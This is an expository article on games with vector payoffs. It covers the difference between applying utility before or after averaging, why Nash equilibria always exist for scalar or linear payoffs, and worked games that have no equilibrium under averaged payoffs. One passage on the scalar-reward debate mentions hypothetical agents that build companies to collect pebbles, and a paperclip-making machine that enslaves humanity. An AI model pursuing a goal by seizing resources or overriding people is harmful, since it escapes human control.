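# Why Vector Payoffs Can Leave Multi-Agent Games Without a Stable Outcome

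## Games whose payoffs are vectors

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The standard model has a set of players (or agents), a list of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player, which is a single number for every combination of actions. The number is higher when the player likes the result better. Often, though, a result matters in several respects, as when a journey both costs money and takes time. A vector payoff has a separate number for each objective. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) describes traffic controllers at two neighbouring junctions, each balancing the number of vehicles it lets through against fairness between its queues. Vehicles that leave one junction join the queues at the other, so each controller's trade-off depends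 on its neighbour's signal plan.

Two guarantees of ordinary game theory may not hold when payoffs are vectors. The first is that every game with finitely many players and actions has a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. The second is that if each coalition gives all its members the same score, agents can always divide into coalitions that no group of them would jointly abandon.

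### Two commuters

*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, introduces vector payoffs with a small game. Two people travel from the same place to the same destination, and each chooses between taxi and train. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 units of time. A train ticket costs 5, and the train takes 30 units of time. If both choose the taxi, they split the fare and pay 10 each. Lower cost and time are better, so the table shows both as negative numbers, with cost first.

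| | Y takes the taxi | Y takes the train |
|---|---|---|
| **X takes the taxi** | X: (−10, −10); Y: (−10, −10) | X: (−20, −10); Y: (−5, −30) |
| **X takes the train** | X: (−5, −30); Y: (−20, −10) | X: (−5, −30); Y: (−5, −30) |

The two commuters affect each other only through the price of a taxi, which halves for each of them when both ride. That alone makes X's best choice depend on Y's.

Players may also choose at random. Suppose Y tosses a coin every morning. If X always takes the taxi, X pays 10 on half the days and 20 on the other half, so the average payoff is (−15, −10). The train gives X (−5, −30) whatever Y does, and if X also tosses a coin, the average is (−10, −20). If each payoff were a single number, X would pick the largest. But the taxi is faster and the train is cheaper, and the table gives no way to decide whether time or money matters more.

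### Players, strategies and equilibrium

Ropke, Roijers and colleagues (2022), in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs*, set out the definitions in a form that carries over from numbers to vectors with little change. A *normal-form game* is a triple $(N, \mathcal{A}, p)$:

- $N$ is a finite set of $n$ players.
- $\mathcal{A} = A_1 \times \cdots \times A_n$, where $A_i$ is the finite set of actions open to player $i$. An element $a$ of $\mathcal{A}$ holds one action for each player and has the name *action profile*.
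- $p = (p_1, \ldots, p_n)$, where $p_i$ assigns a real number to each action profile: the payoff of player $i$.

The game is one-shot. Everyone picks an action, and the profile fixes the payoffs.

A *mixed strategy* $s_i$ is a probability distribution over player $i$'s actions, and a *pure strategy* is the special case that puts probability 1 on a single action. The players randomise independently of one another, so the probability of a profile $a$ is the product of the individual probabilities, $s(a) = s_1(a_1) \cdots s_n(a_n)$. With $s$ for the strategies of all players together, player $i$'s expected payoff is the sum of the payoffs, each weighted by its probability:

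$$p_i(s) = \sum_{a} s(a)\, p_i(a).$$

We write $s_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone except player $i$. A *best response* to $s_{-i}$ is a strategy $s_i^*$ such that $p_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \geq p_i(s_i, s_{-i})$ for every strategy $s_i$ available to the player. There may be several best responses. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others.

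In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1, mutual defection gives each −2, and a lone defector gets 0 while the other gets −3. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would be better off cooperating. A Nash equilibrium, though stable, can therefore be a poor outcome. It may also require players to choose at random. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can exploit any strategy other than playing each option with probability one third, so the only equilibrium is mixed.

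A *multi-objective normal-form game* differs only in its payoffs. There are $d \geq 2$ objectives, and the payoff function $\mathbf{p}_i$ (in bold, to mark a vector) assigns a vector of $d$ numbers to each action profile. The formula for the expected payoff still works, objective by objective, as it did for the commuters. But the definition of a best response compares payoffs using $\geq$, which cannot rank (−15, −10) and (−5, −30) until someone specifies how much money a unit of time is worth.

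### Utility functions

A *utility function* $u_i$ supplies that judgement. It turns a payoff vector into the single number by which player $i$ ranks it. The simplest kind is linear, a weighted sum of the objectives:

$$u_i(\mathbf{p}_i) = \sum_{o} w_{i,o}\, p_{i,o},$$

where $p_{i,o}$ is player $i$'s payoff on objective $o$ and $w_{i,o}$ is the weight that the player puts on it. The weights are usually non-negative and sum to 1.

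If a commuter puts weight $w$ on cost and $1-w$ on time, a shared taxi is worth −10 for any $w$, a taxi alone is worth $-10-10w$, and the train is worth $-30+25w$. A commuter with $w$ below 4/7 prefers the taxi whatever the other person does, and one with $w$ above 4/5 prefers the train. Between those values, a commuter prefers the taxi only if the other person takes it too. Two commuters who both have $w = 0.7$ value a shared taxi at −10, the train at −12.5 and a lone taxi at −17, so there are two Nash equilibria, one in which both take the taxi and one in which both take the train. If one of them has $w = 0.9$ instead, that commuter values the train at −7.5 and takes it regardless. The other would then have to pay the full taxi fare, and so takes the train too. Both taking the train is now the only equilibrium, even though the payoff vectors have not changed.

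Weighted sums are natural where each objective has a price. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mine that produces several minerals. The weights are the day's prices per kilo, and the utility is the market value of the output. But a weighted sum cannot represent every preference the mine's owner might have. Suppose there are two minerals and three possible sites, which yield (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), amounts chosen here for illustration. For any pair of weights that sums to 1, at least one of the single-mineral sites scores 5 or more, while the mixed site scores 4. An owner who prefers the mixed site, perhaps to serve clients who want different minerals, must therefore have a non-linear utility function.

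*A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) uses two non-linear functions. The product $p_1 \cdot p_2$ favours balance, giving 4 for the vector (2, 2) and 0 for (4, 0). The sum of squares $p_1^2 + p_2^2$ favours concentration, giving 8 and 16 for the same two vectors. The paper also describes a threshold function, which is zero until some objective reaches a required minimum. A commuter who must not arrive late has such preferences, and the function jumps at the deadline.

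Most of this literature assumes that a utility function is *monotonically increasing*, meaning that more of any objective never makes a player worse off. The product satisfies this only when no payoff is negative. In the commuter table, it would rate a lone taxi at (−20)·(−10) = 200 and a shared one at 100, although the lone taxi costs more and is no faster. Rădulescu and colleagues therefore set the utility to 0 whenever any payoff is negative.

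Agents can receive the same payoff vector and value it differently. The 2019 survey by Rădulescu and colleagues gives the example of friends choosing a holiday who care about its cost, the distance from the hotel to the beach, the hours of sun and the number of museums nearby. They will all go on the same holiday, so each gets the same vector, but one friend would give up a lot of sun for a museum and another would not. The same happens when players team up for a quest in an online game and one wants experience points while another wants gear. Agents' interests can also differ because their payoff vectors differ. In the commuter game, the two travellers can receive different payoffs, and then their interests differ even if their utility functions are identical.

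All this assumes that each player's utility function can be written down. *MOMAland* (2024), a set of benchmarks for learning agents with several objectives, reports that most work on such agents assumes known utility functions, mostly in one-shot games. This can be a strong assumption about people. For example, a patient weighing the chance of a cure against side effects may be able to rank a few specific treatments but not state a formula that covers every possible one.

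### Before the average or after it

Once players randomise, a utility function can enter the calculation at two points. A player can apply it to each outcome and then average the results. This is the criterion of *expected scalarised returns*, or ESR ("scalarised" means turned into a single number):

$$\text{ESR:}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[u_i(\mathbf{p}_i)\right] = \sum_{a} s(a)\, u_i(\mathbf{p}_i(a)).$$

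Here $s(a)$ is again the probability of the action profile $a$.

Or the player can average the payoff vectors first and apply the utility function once, to the average. This is the criterion of *scalarised expected returns*, or SER:

$$\text{SER:}\quad u_i\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{p}_i\right]\right) = u_i\Big(\sum_{a} s(a)\, \mathbf{p}_i(a)\Big).$$

Ropke and colleagues show the difference between ESR and SER with a commuter who cares about speed and comfort and has the utility function $p_1 \cdot p_2$. Each trip's payoff is (0, 2) or (2, 0) with equal chance. Under ESR, every trip has a utility of 0 because one factor is always 0, so the average utility is also 0. Under SER, the payoffs are averaged first, giving (1, 1), which has a utility of 1.

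ESR and SER always agree for a linear utility function, since the weighted sum of an average is the average of the weighted sums. This helps explain why researchers went so long without commenting on the choice between them. According to the 2020 article by Rădulescu and colleagues, researchers have discussed vector-payoff games since Blackwell introduced them in 1956, but nearly all the analysis used linear utility functions. Game theorists typically applied the utility function directly to the payoff table, which amounts to ESR, while researchers on single learning agents with several objectives typically used SER. Individual papers in either field seldom explained the choice.

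Under ESR, applying each player's utility function to every cell of the payoff table turns a vector game into an ordinary one with single-number payoffs, which Ropke and colleagues call the *trade-off game*. The commuters' values above, −10, −12.5 and −17, were entries in such a game. No table of single numbers is enough for SER with a non-linear utility function, because the utility of a mixed strategy is then not generally the average of the utilities in the cells.

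The right criterion depends on what the player cares about. According to *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021), ESR fits when utility comes from carrying out a plan once, and SER fits when it comes from carrying it out many times. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) give an example of each in *It's a matter of timescale*. A patient goes through a course of treatment once and has no use for the average result over many patients. A company that processes large numbers of videos a day on its servers cares about average power use, throughput and delay more than about any single video. SER also suits a commuter who must keep to a monthly travel budget and be on time at least three days out of four, since these are conditions on averages. ESR suits a commuter who cannot be late even once.

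Lin and colleagues object that ESR can favour a choice that is worse on average in every objective than an available alternative. They take three actions with payoffs (0.4, 0.4), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the utility function $\sqrt{v_1} + \sqrt{v_2}$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two payoffs. The first action has a utility of about 1.26 and the other two have 1 each, so a player under ESR takes the first. An even mixture of the other two would average (0.5, 0.5), which is higher on both objectives. The objection is a strong one for someone who plays repeatedly and can collect that average. Someone who plays the mixture once gets either (0, 1) or (1, 0), never (0.5, 0.5), and so has a good reason to prefer the first action.

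Players in the same game may also differ in their criterion. Ropke and colleagues describe a shared gym in an apartment block, with a treadmill and some weights, and two objectives, cardiovascular health and strength. An occasional visitor likes running far more than lifting and judges each workout by itself (ESR). An athlete wants a balanced routine, uses the product of the two objectives as the utility function, and judges the average over many sessions (SER). Running is better for the visitor whatever the athlete does. When the visitor runs, the athlete gets (4, 1) from running and (1, 4) from lifting, so either one alone has a utility of 4, while splitting sessions evenly gives an average of (2.5, 2.5) and a utility of 6.25. In the only Nash equilibrium, the visitor always runs and the athlete splits sessions evenly. An analyst who applied ESR to both players would miss the benefit of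 the even split, because under ESR its utility is 4, the same as always running.

A single decision-maker may need both criteria at once. Mertens and colleagues consider a company that assigns three workers to three tasks with toxic materials over a 30-day month, where both the total dose in one month and the average over many months cause harm. In their simulation, a scheduler that optimised for ESR rotated the workers and kept each of them close to the monthly limit. A scheduler that optimised for SER rotated the two most experienced workers and left the third unprotected. They present this only as an illustration. They ran three random seeds and used a different learning algorithm for each criterion, so part of the difference may come from the algorithms.

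## Why scalar payoffs guarantee an equilibrium, and which vector games inherit it

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies if each player's payoff is a single number. He described equilibria as the fixed points of a certain map, then used a theorem Shizuo Kakutani had proved in 1941 to show that a fixed point exists, without constructing one. Most of the theorem's conditions also hold for vector payoffs, but one can fail.

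### Nash's proof

In the game of matching pennies, two players, X and Y, each show heads or tails. If the coins match, X wins 1 from Y, and otherwise Y wins 1 from X. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because the loser would rather have shown the other side. Let $p$ be the probability that X shows heads and $q$ the probability that Y does. X's expected payoff is then

$$(2p-1)(2q-1),$$

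and Y's is the same with a minus sign. If $q$ is above 1/2, X's payoff rises with $p$, so the best response is $p = 1$. If $q$ is below 1/2, it is $p = 0$. At exactly $q = 1/2$ the payoff is zero whatever X does, so every $p$ from 0 to 1 is a best response. Y's best responses run the other way: $q = 0$ when $p$ is above 1/2, $q = 1$ when it is below, and anything at all when $p = 1/2$. Only $p = q = 1/2$ makes both players' strategies best responses at once.

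For the general proof, let $S$ be the set of all strategy profiles, and let $B(s)$ be the set of profiles in which every player gives a best response to what the others do in $s$. An equilibrium is a profile $s^*$ that belongs to $B(s^*)$, which makes it a fixed point of $B$. By Kakutani's theorem a fixed point exists if

- $S$ is non-empty, compact and convex,
- $B(s)$ is non-empty and convex for every $s$,
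- $B$ has a closed graph.

A set is *convex* if it contains every mixture of any two of its points, and *compact* (in ordinary space) if it is bounded and includes its boundary. A player with two actions chooses a point on a line segment, and a player with three actions chooses a point in a triangle. These shapes are compact and convex, as is the corresponding shape for any finite number of actions. A game with infinitely many actions may have no equilibrium. For example, suppose two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins. This game has no equilibrium because the players cannot both be certain of winning, and a player who is not certain can always improve by naming higher numbers.

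Expected payoff is a sum of products of probabilities, so it is continuous, which means a small change in anyone's strategy changes it only a little. A continuous function on a compact set always reaches a maximum, so every player has at least one best response to anything the others do, and $B(s)$ is never empty.

The convexity of $B(s)$ comes from a stronger property. With the other players' strategies fixed, a player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities. For any two strategies $s_i$ and $t_i$ and any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

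$$p_i(\lambda s_i + (1-\lambda) t_i,\, s_{-i}) = \lambda\, p_i(s_i, s_{-i}) + (1-\lambda)\, p_i(t_i, s_{-i}).$$

If $s_i$ and $t_i$ are both best responses, each gives the maximum payoff $m$, and mixing them with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ gives $\lambda m + (1-\lambda) m = m$. So any mixture of two best responses is also a best response. This can fail when the utility function is non-linear.

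A closed graph means that a limit of best responses is a best response to the limit of the other players' strategies. Suppose those strategies converge, and player $i$'s best responses to them converge to a strategy $t_i$. Each best response gives player $i$ at least as high a payoff as any alternative. Because payoffs are continuous, the same inequality holds in the limit, so $t_i$ is a best response to the limit strategies. All of Kakutani's conditions now hold, so a fixed point exists, and it is a Nash equilibrium.

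Matching pennies can lose its equilibrium when best-response sets are not convex. Suppose X disliked mixing, so that at $q = 1/2$ only the two pure strategies were best responses. X would still have a best response to every strategy of Y's, and the best-response graph would still be closed, but the game would have no equilibrium. If X plays heads, Y plays tails, so X switches to tails, Y switches to heads, and X switches back.

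The proof works under a weaker condition than linearity. For games with continuous payoffs, Ropke and colleagues require only that payoffs be quasiconcave in a player's own strategy, meaning that mixing two strategies never gives the player a lower payoff than the worse of the two.

### Utility applied to each outcome

Rădulescu and colleagues use the trade-off game to prove that every finite vector game has a Nash equilibrium under ESR. The players and actions stay the same, and each payoff vector gives way to the number

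$$f_i(a) = u_i(\mathbf{p}_i(a)).$$

A player's expected payoff in the trade-off game, $\sum_a s(a) f_i(a)$, equals that player's ESR in the vector game. The two games therefore have the same best responses and equilibria, and by Nash's theorem at least one equilibrium exists.

The proof works for utility functions of any shape, because the table has finitely many cells and the game depends only on the utilities of those cells. A utility function may jump at a deadline, or even fall as a payoff rises.

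For example, in a modified game of matching pennies, both players receive the vector (1, 0) when the coins match and (0, 1) when they do not. However complicated the players' utility functions are, it matters only whether each player rates (1, 0) above, below or equal to (0, 1). If both prefer a match, both showing heads is an equilibrium. If one prefers a match and the other a mismatch, the game is ordinary matching pennies, and in equilibrium each shows heads half the time. Because the players always receive identical vectors, any conflict comes entirely from their utility functions, yet an equilibrium still exists.

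### Weighted sums

The other safe case is linear utility, where ESR and SER agree. The proof takes one line:

$$u_i\Big(\sum_a s(a)\,\mathbf{p}_i(a)\Big) = \sum_o w_{i,o} \sum_a s(a)\, p_{i,o}(a) = \sum_a s(a) \sum_o w_{i,o}\, p_{i,o}(a) = \sum_a s(a)\, u_i(\mathbf{p}_i(a)).$$

The left-hand side is the player's SER and the right-hand side is the ESR. The middle step only changes the order of two finite sums. Since the equality holds for every strategy profile, players rank their strategies the same way under both criteria, so the equilibria are the same. An equilibrium always exists under ESR, so one also exists under SER.

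Rădulescu and colleagues reach the result using Jensen's inequality, which relates a function of an average to the average of the function and becomes an equality when the function is linear. For a nonlinear convex or concave utility function, it gives only an inequality between SER and ESR, which is not enough to tell whether a strategy that is best under one criterion is also best under the other.

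Vector payoffs alone are not enough to remove a Nash equilibrium, however differently the players weight the objectives. In the vector version of matching pennies, suppose X puts weight 0.9 on the first objective and Y puts 0.2 on it. X values a match at 0.9 and a mismatch at 0.1, while Y values them at 0.2 and 0.8. In equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time, the average vector is (0.5, 0.5), and both players have a utility of 0.5.

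With linear utility, a player also gains nothing by mixing against a fixed strategy. The value of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the values of its actions, so it cannot exceed the best of them, and some pure action is always a best response. In matching pennies, a player tosses a coin only to stop the opponent from exploiting a pattern. The athlete in the shared gym, whose utility is not linear, has a reason to mix even though the other player's strategy is fixed.

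### Why one decision-maker always has an optimum

Suppose a single decision-maker has $k$ options with payoff vectors $\mathbf{v}_1, \ldots, \mathbf{v}_k$ and takes option $j$ with probability $x_j$. The average payoff is $\sum_j x_j \mathbf{v}_j$. With two objectives, the achievable averages fill a polygon (or a line segment), which is compact. A continuous utility function has a maximum on a compact set, so there is always an optimum under SER. This argument doesn't require a fixed-point theorem because nobody else reacts to the choice.

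The optimum may be a mixture. Suppose the owner of the mining sites that yield (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) has a utility equal to the product of the two amounts. Each single-mineral site has a utility of 0, and the mixed site has a utility of 16. An owner who judges the long-run average can split the time equally between the two single-mineral sites, which gives (5, 5) and a utility of 25. An owner who had to stay at one site could get at most 16.

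If the utility function is not continuous, a player may have no best choice. Suppose the options are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the utility equals the second payoff if the first is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Taking the first option with probability $x$ gives a utility of $1 - x$ for any $x$ above zero, but 0 at $x = 0$. Any positive $x$ can be improved by making it smaller, so no choice is best. If the first payoff must instead be at least 0.3, then $x = 0.3$ is the best choice and gives 0.7. The threshold function that Rădulescu and colleagues describe also avoids the problem, because reaching the minimum exactly is enough.

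Each player faces this same problem once the others' strategies are fixed, so with continuous utility functions every player has a best response, even under SER. The difficulty is getting everyone to play a best response at the same time. When X changes strategy, the average payoffs Y can achieve change, and Y's new best response may give X a reason to change again.

In their survey, Rădulescu and colleagues observe that if all members of a team receive the same vectors and share a utility function, an analyst can treat the team as a single agent that picks everybody's actions. If that utility function is continuous, the team has a Nash equilibrium under SER even when its members must randomise independently. Their shared utility is then a continuous function on a compact set of strategy profiles, so it has a maximum, and no member can gain by departing from that maximum alone because any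 gain would raise the shared utility above it. A game with continuous utility functions can therefore lack a Nash equilibrium under SER only if the players differ in the vectors they receive or in how they value them.

### Is a single reward enough?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and the reward is usually a single number, or scalar. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that maximising such a reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce intelligence and all its associated abilities. For example, a squirrel trying to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals about where they are. This claim about the abilities that arise from pursuing one goal differs from the *reward hypothesis*, an older conjecture that scalar rewards can represent all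 goals.

Silver and colleagues think scalar rewards can represent many goals, including weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk. They regard learning with several objectives as a specialised problem and argue that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward would cover it.

They take a similar view of games. They consider one agent that maximises its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment, rather than looking for an equilibrium. They argue that this agent can earn more reward than it would with an equilibrium strategy, because it can exploit other agents' mistakes. Its optimisation problem also has a unique optimal value, whereas a game may have several equilibria with different payoffs. They accept that the agent may have to randomise to avoid exploitation, as in matching pennies.

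Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, agree that a scalar reward can account for some abilities, such as imitation, but reject it as a general model. One of their objections is that no weighted sum can select some reasonable compromises, such as the (4, 4) mining site. They also point to *lexicographic* preferences, where one objective has absolute priority and the other only breaks ties. No single number can represent these in general. In a finite table, though, a large enough weight on the first objective ranks the cells correctly, so this objection applies only when players must also rank the averages that mixing produces.

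Vamplew and colleagues also argue that vectors make an agent more adaptable. An agent that has learned about each objective separately can change its behaviour quickly when priorities change, while one that has seen only the combined score has to learn again. They also reverse the argument about generality, since a scalar is a vector with one entry and methods for vectors therefore already cover scalar problems. In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, a short restatement of the case, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) add that turning a vector into a scalar always limits some of the agent's capabilities.

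Part of the dispute is about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects and might learn to quarry stone, develop new technology or build a company to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources. They think designers are more likely to specify what they want correctly if they list the objectives separately. That is a reason to prefer vector rewards in practice, but it doesn't affect whether games have equilibria.

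They say that the difference between vectors and scalars is especially clear with several agents, because vector games may have no Nash equilibrium and agents with several criteria may have no stable way to form coalitions, even when everyone's utility function is known. But a Nash equilibrium can be missing only under SER with non-linear utility. Stable coalitions can be missing under linear utility too, but in that case a single number represents each agent's preferences. Stability fails because the agents rank the coalitions differently, so the result does not show that any one agent needs a vector reward.

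A simpler example with only one agent does show a limit of scalar rewards. The commuter's trips give (0, 2) or (2, 0), and under SER the commuter prefers an even mixture of the two to either trip alone. If we replace the vectors with scalar rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the mixture earns $(r_1 + r_2)/2$ on average, which is never more than the larger reward. So no pair of scalar rewards can make the mixture better than both trips.

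A defender of scalar rewards can answer that a reward can depend on more than one trip, since the environment in the framework of Silver and colleagues can take the agent's whole history into account. A reward at the end of each month, equal to the utility of that month's average trip, would make the commuter alternate between the two trips. But this reward changes the game. The player now chooses a plan for the month, which may respond to what others did on earlier days, rather than one mixed strategy to repeat every day. Because a month has finitely many days, there are finitely many plans, and Nash's theorem applies to the game in which players choose among them. That doesn't imply that the daily game has an equilibrium under SER.

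### Applying the utility function in advance

Even for a single agent, turning vectors into scalars before solving a problem requires a utility function that exists and is known beforehand. Rădulescu and colleagues note in their survey that the resulting problem must also be feasible to solve. The function may not be known beforehand if, for example, the objectives are goods sold on an open market, because their prices may change before the planning is finished.

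Suppose that everyone's utility function is known and the calculations are easy. Applying the functions to the table in advance is then correct for ESR and for linear utility. A small game from Ropke and colleagues shows what can go wrong otherwise. Two players choose between actions A and B, and both receive the same vector:

| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses A** | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
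| **Player chooses B** | (0, 1) | (−10, 0) |

Both players have the utility function $0.1\,p_1 + \max(0, p_1)\cdot\max(0, p_2)$. Applied to each cell, it gives 0.1 when both choose A, 0 when they choose differently and −1 when both choose B. Action A is then better whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium of the trade-off game is for both to choose A, which gives each a utility of 0.1.

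Under SER, that is not an equilibrium. If the other player always chooses A, a player who chooses A with probability $x$ gets the average vector $(x, 1-x)$, which has a utility of

$$0.1x + x(1-x).$$

This is highest at $x = 0.55$, where it equals 0.3025, about three times the utility of always choosing A. The other player, who receives the same vectors, cannot do better than always choosing A. So it is an equilibrium under SER for one player to choose A with probability 0.55 while the other always chooses A. An analyst who had applied the utility function in advance would have missed this equilibrium.

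Under SER, the utility function can be applied in advance, but this requires an infinite table. Ropke and colleagues treat every mixed strategy as an action and assign to each profile $s$ the payoff $u_i(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{p}_i(s)])$. With continuous utility functions, these new payoffs are continuous and the strategy sets are still compact and convex. But the payoffs may not be linear in a player's own probabilities, so a mixture of two best responses may not be a best response and Kakutani's theorem may not apply. In one game that Rădulescu and colleagues study, the trade-off game has an equilibrium in which the players' utilities are 10 and 3, but the vector game has no equilibrium under SER.

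## Games with no Nash equilibrium when average payoffs are judged

Under SER with non-linear utility functions, a game can lack a Nash equilibrium even if every utility function is continuous and every player wants more of each objective. In the first example below, the players receive the same payoff vector but value it differently, and in the second, they share a utility function but receive different vectors.

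### The (Im)balancing act game

Rădulescu and colleagues prove this with a game that has two players, two objectives and three actions: left (L), middle (M) and right (R). Both players receive the vector in the table.

| | Column plays L | Column plays M | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays L** | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| **Row plays M** | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| **Row plays R** | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

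For example, two partners might run a workshop that makes chairs and tables, each working two hours a day. L means spending both hours on chairs, R means both on tables, and M means one hour on each. The vector lists the workshop's total hours on chairs, then on tables.

The row player's utility is the sum of squares, $p_1^2 + p_2^2$, so this partner wants the workshop to specialise and doesn't mind in what. The column player's utility is the product, $p_1 \cdot p_2$, so this partner wants an even split. Under SER, both partners apply their utilities to the average payoffs over many days.

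The game becomes simple if we score L as 1, M as 0 and R as −1. Let $r$ be the row player's average score and $c$ the column player's. Someone who plays L with probability 0.6, M with 0.3 and R with 0.1 has an average score of 0.5, and every score from −1 to 1 is possible. Each point of score moves one hour from tables to chairs, so the average vector is

$$(2 + r + c,\; 2 - r - c),$$

and the utilities are

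$$u_1 = (2+r+c)^2 + (2-r-c)^2 = 8 + 2(r+c)^2,$$

$$u_2 = (2+r+c)(2-r-c) = 4 - (r+c)^2.$$

The row player wants $r + c$ to be as far from zero as possible, and the column player wants it to be exactly zero. The column player can always make it zero by choosing $c = -r$, so $r + c$ must be zero in any equilibrium, which gives the row player a utility of 8. But if $c$ is zero or positive, the row player can play L to make $r + c$ at least 1, and if $c$ is negative, the row player can play R to make it less than −1. Either way the row player gets at least 10, so the game has no equilibrium.

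If the players take turns responding to each other, their choices cycle. Suppose the row player plays L and the column player responds with R, for an average of (2, 2). The row player then switches to R, which gives (0, 4) and utilities of 16 and 0. The column player switches to L to restore the balance, the row player also switches to L, and the column player goes back to R.

Nash's proof fails here because Kakutani's theorem requires each player's best-response sets to be convex, and the row player's are not. When $c = 0$, L and R are each worth 10 to the row player, but an even mixture of them gives (2, 2) and is worth only 8. As $c$ passes through zero, the row player's best response therefore jumps from $r = -1$ to $r = 1$. The column player's best responses, the strategies with $c = -r$, do form a convex set, so one player's dislike of mixtures is enough to remove the equilibrium.

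The players' interests are also directly opposed, since $u_1 + 2u_2 = 16$ whatever they do. In an ordinary game of this kind, a player loses nothing by announcing a well-chosen mixed strategy in advance. Here, each player would rather have the other commit first. If the row player commits first, the column player cancels the imbalance and the row player gets 8. If the column player commits first, their best choice is $c = 0$, and the row player gets 10.

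Under ESR, the same table gives this trade-off game, with the row player's utility first:

| | Column plays L | Column plays M | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays L** | 16, 0 | 10, 3 | 8, 4 |
| **Row plays M** | 10, 3 | 8, 4 | 10, 3 |
| **Row plays R** | 8, 4 | 10, 3 | 16, 0 |

In equilibrium, the column player always plays M, and the row player plays L with some probability $x$ between 1/4 and 3/4 and R otherwise. Against M, the row player gets 10 from L, R or any mixture of the two. The column player gets 3 from M, $4 - 4x$ from L and $4x$ from R, so neither L nor R is better than M in that range. Rădulescu and colleagues give the case $x = 1/2$. Under SER, that strategy gives the row player 8, while always playing L would give 10.

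They also study the game without M. Under SER, removing M changes nothing important, because an even mixture of L and R has the same average score as M, so all the formulas above still hold. Under ESR, the game becomes a form of matching pennies, in which both players mix evenly and get utilities of 12 and 2. The column player got 3 when M was available, because an hour on each product every day is better than a coin toss for someone who judges each day separately.

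### Two players with the same utility function

In a game from Ropke and colleagues, both players use the sum of squares as their utility function, but their payoff vectors differ. The row player's vector comes first in each cell.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | (2, 0); (1, 0) | (1, 0); (0, 2) |
| **Row plays B** | (0, 1); (2, 0) | (0, 2); (0, 1) |

Suppose the column player plays A with probability $q$. The row player's average vector is then $(1+q, 0)$ from A and $(0, 2-q)$ from B, with utilities of $(1+q)^2$ and $(2-q)^2$. So A is better when $q > 1/2$, and B is better when $q < 1/2$.

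At exactly $q = 1/2$, the two actions give (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5), which are worth 2.25 each. If the row player mixes them, playing A with probability $p$, the utility is

$$(1.5p)^2 + (1.5(1-p))^2 = 2.25\left(p^2 + (1-p)^2\right).$$

This equals 2.25 only at $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, so the row player's best-response set consists of two separate points. An even mixture gives (0.75, 0.75) and is worth 1.125, half as much as either action alone.

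The column player has the opposite incentive. If the row player plays A with probability $p$, the column player gets $(2-p, 0)$ from A and $(0, 1+p)$ from B, so A is better when $p$ is below 1/2 and B is better when $p$ is above 1/2. At $p = 1/2$, the column player's only best responses are also pure A and pure B.

Neither player ever mixes in a best response, so an equilibrium would have to be one of the four cells, but in each cell a player can gain by switching. If both play A, the column player can raise their utility from 1 to 4 by switching to B. The row player can then do the same by switching to B. The column player then returns to A, and the row player follows.

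Ropke and colleagues trace this to *strictly quasiconvex* utility functions, for which a mixture of two different vectors is always worse than the better of the two. A best response for a player with such a function can mix actions only if they all give the same average vector. That can't happen in this game, because A never gives the row player anything on the second objective and B never gives the row player anything on the first. The sum of squares is also strictly convex, so even strict convexity does not guarantee an equilibrium.

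Under ESR, the game is matching pennies with different payoffs. The row player gets 4 when the actions match and 1 when they don't, and the column player gets the reverse. In equilibrium, both players choose each action half the time, and each has an expected utility of 2.5. Under SER, the same strategies give each player 1.125, and either player could double that by always playing the same action.

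### How far the players are from an equilibrium

These examples would matter less if players could come as close to an equilibrium as they liked, or if a tiny change in the payoffs created one. To check both possibilities, define a player's *gain* at a profile as the most the player could add to their utility by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium is a profile at which everyone's gain is zero.

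In the (Im)balancing act game, the row player can always raise the distance of $r + c$ from zero to $1 + |c|$, and the column player can always reduce it to zero. Their gains are therefore

$$g_1 = 2\left[(1+|c|)^2 - (r+c)^2\right], \qquad g_2 = (r+c)^2.$$

Adding the first to twice the second gives

$$g_1 + 2g_2 = 2(1+|c|)^2 \geq 2.$$

If both gains were below 2/3, this sum would be below 2, so at every profile at least one player can gain 2/3 or more. The players come closest to an equilibrium when the column player always plays M and the row player plays L about 91% of the time and R the rest, or the other way round. Their utilities are then about 9.33 and 3.33, and each could gain exactly 2/3.

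This number depends on the units of utility. The row player's utility runs from 8 to 16 and the column player's from 0 to 4. If we rescale both to run from 0 to 1, at least one player can always gain 1/8.

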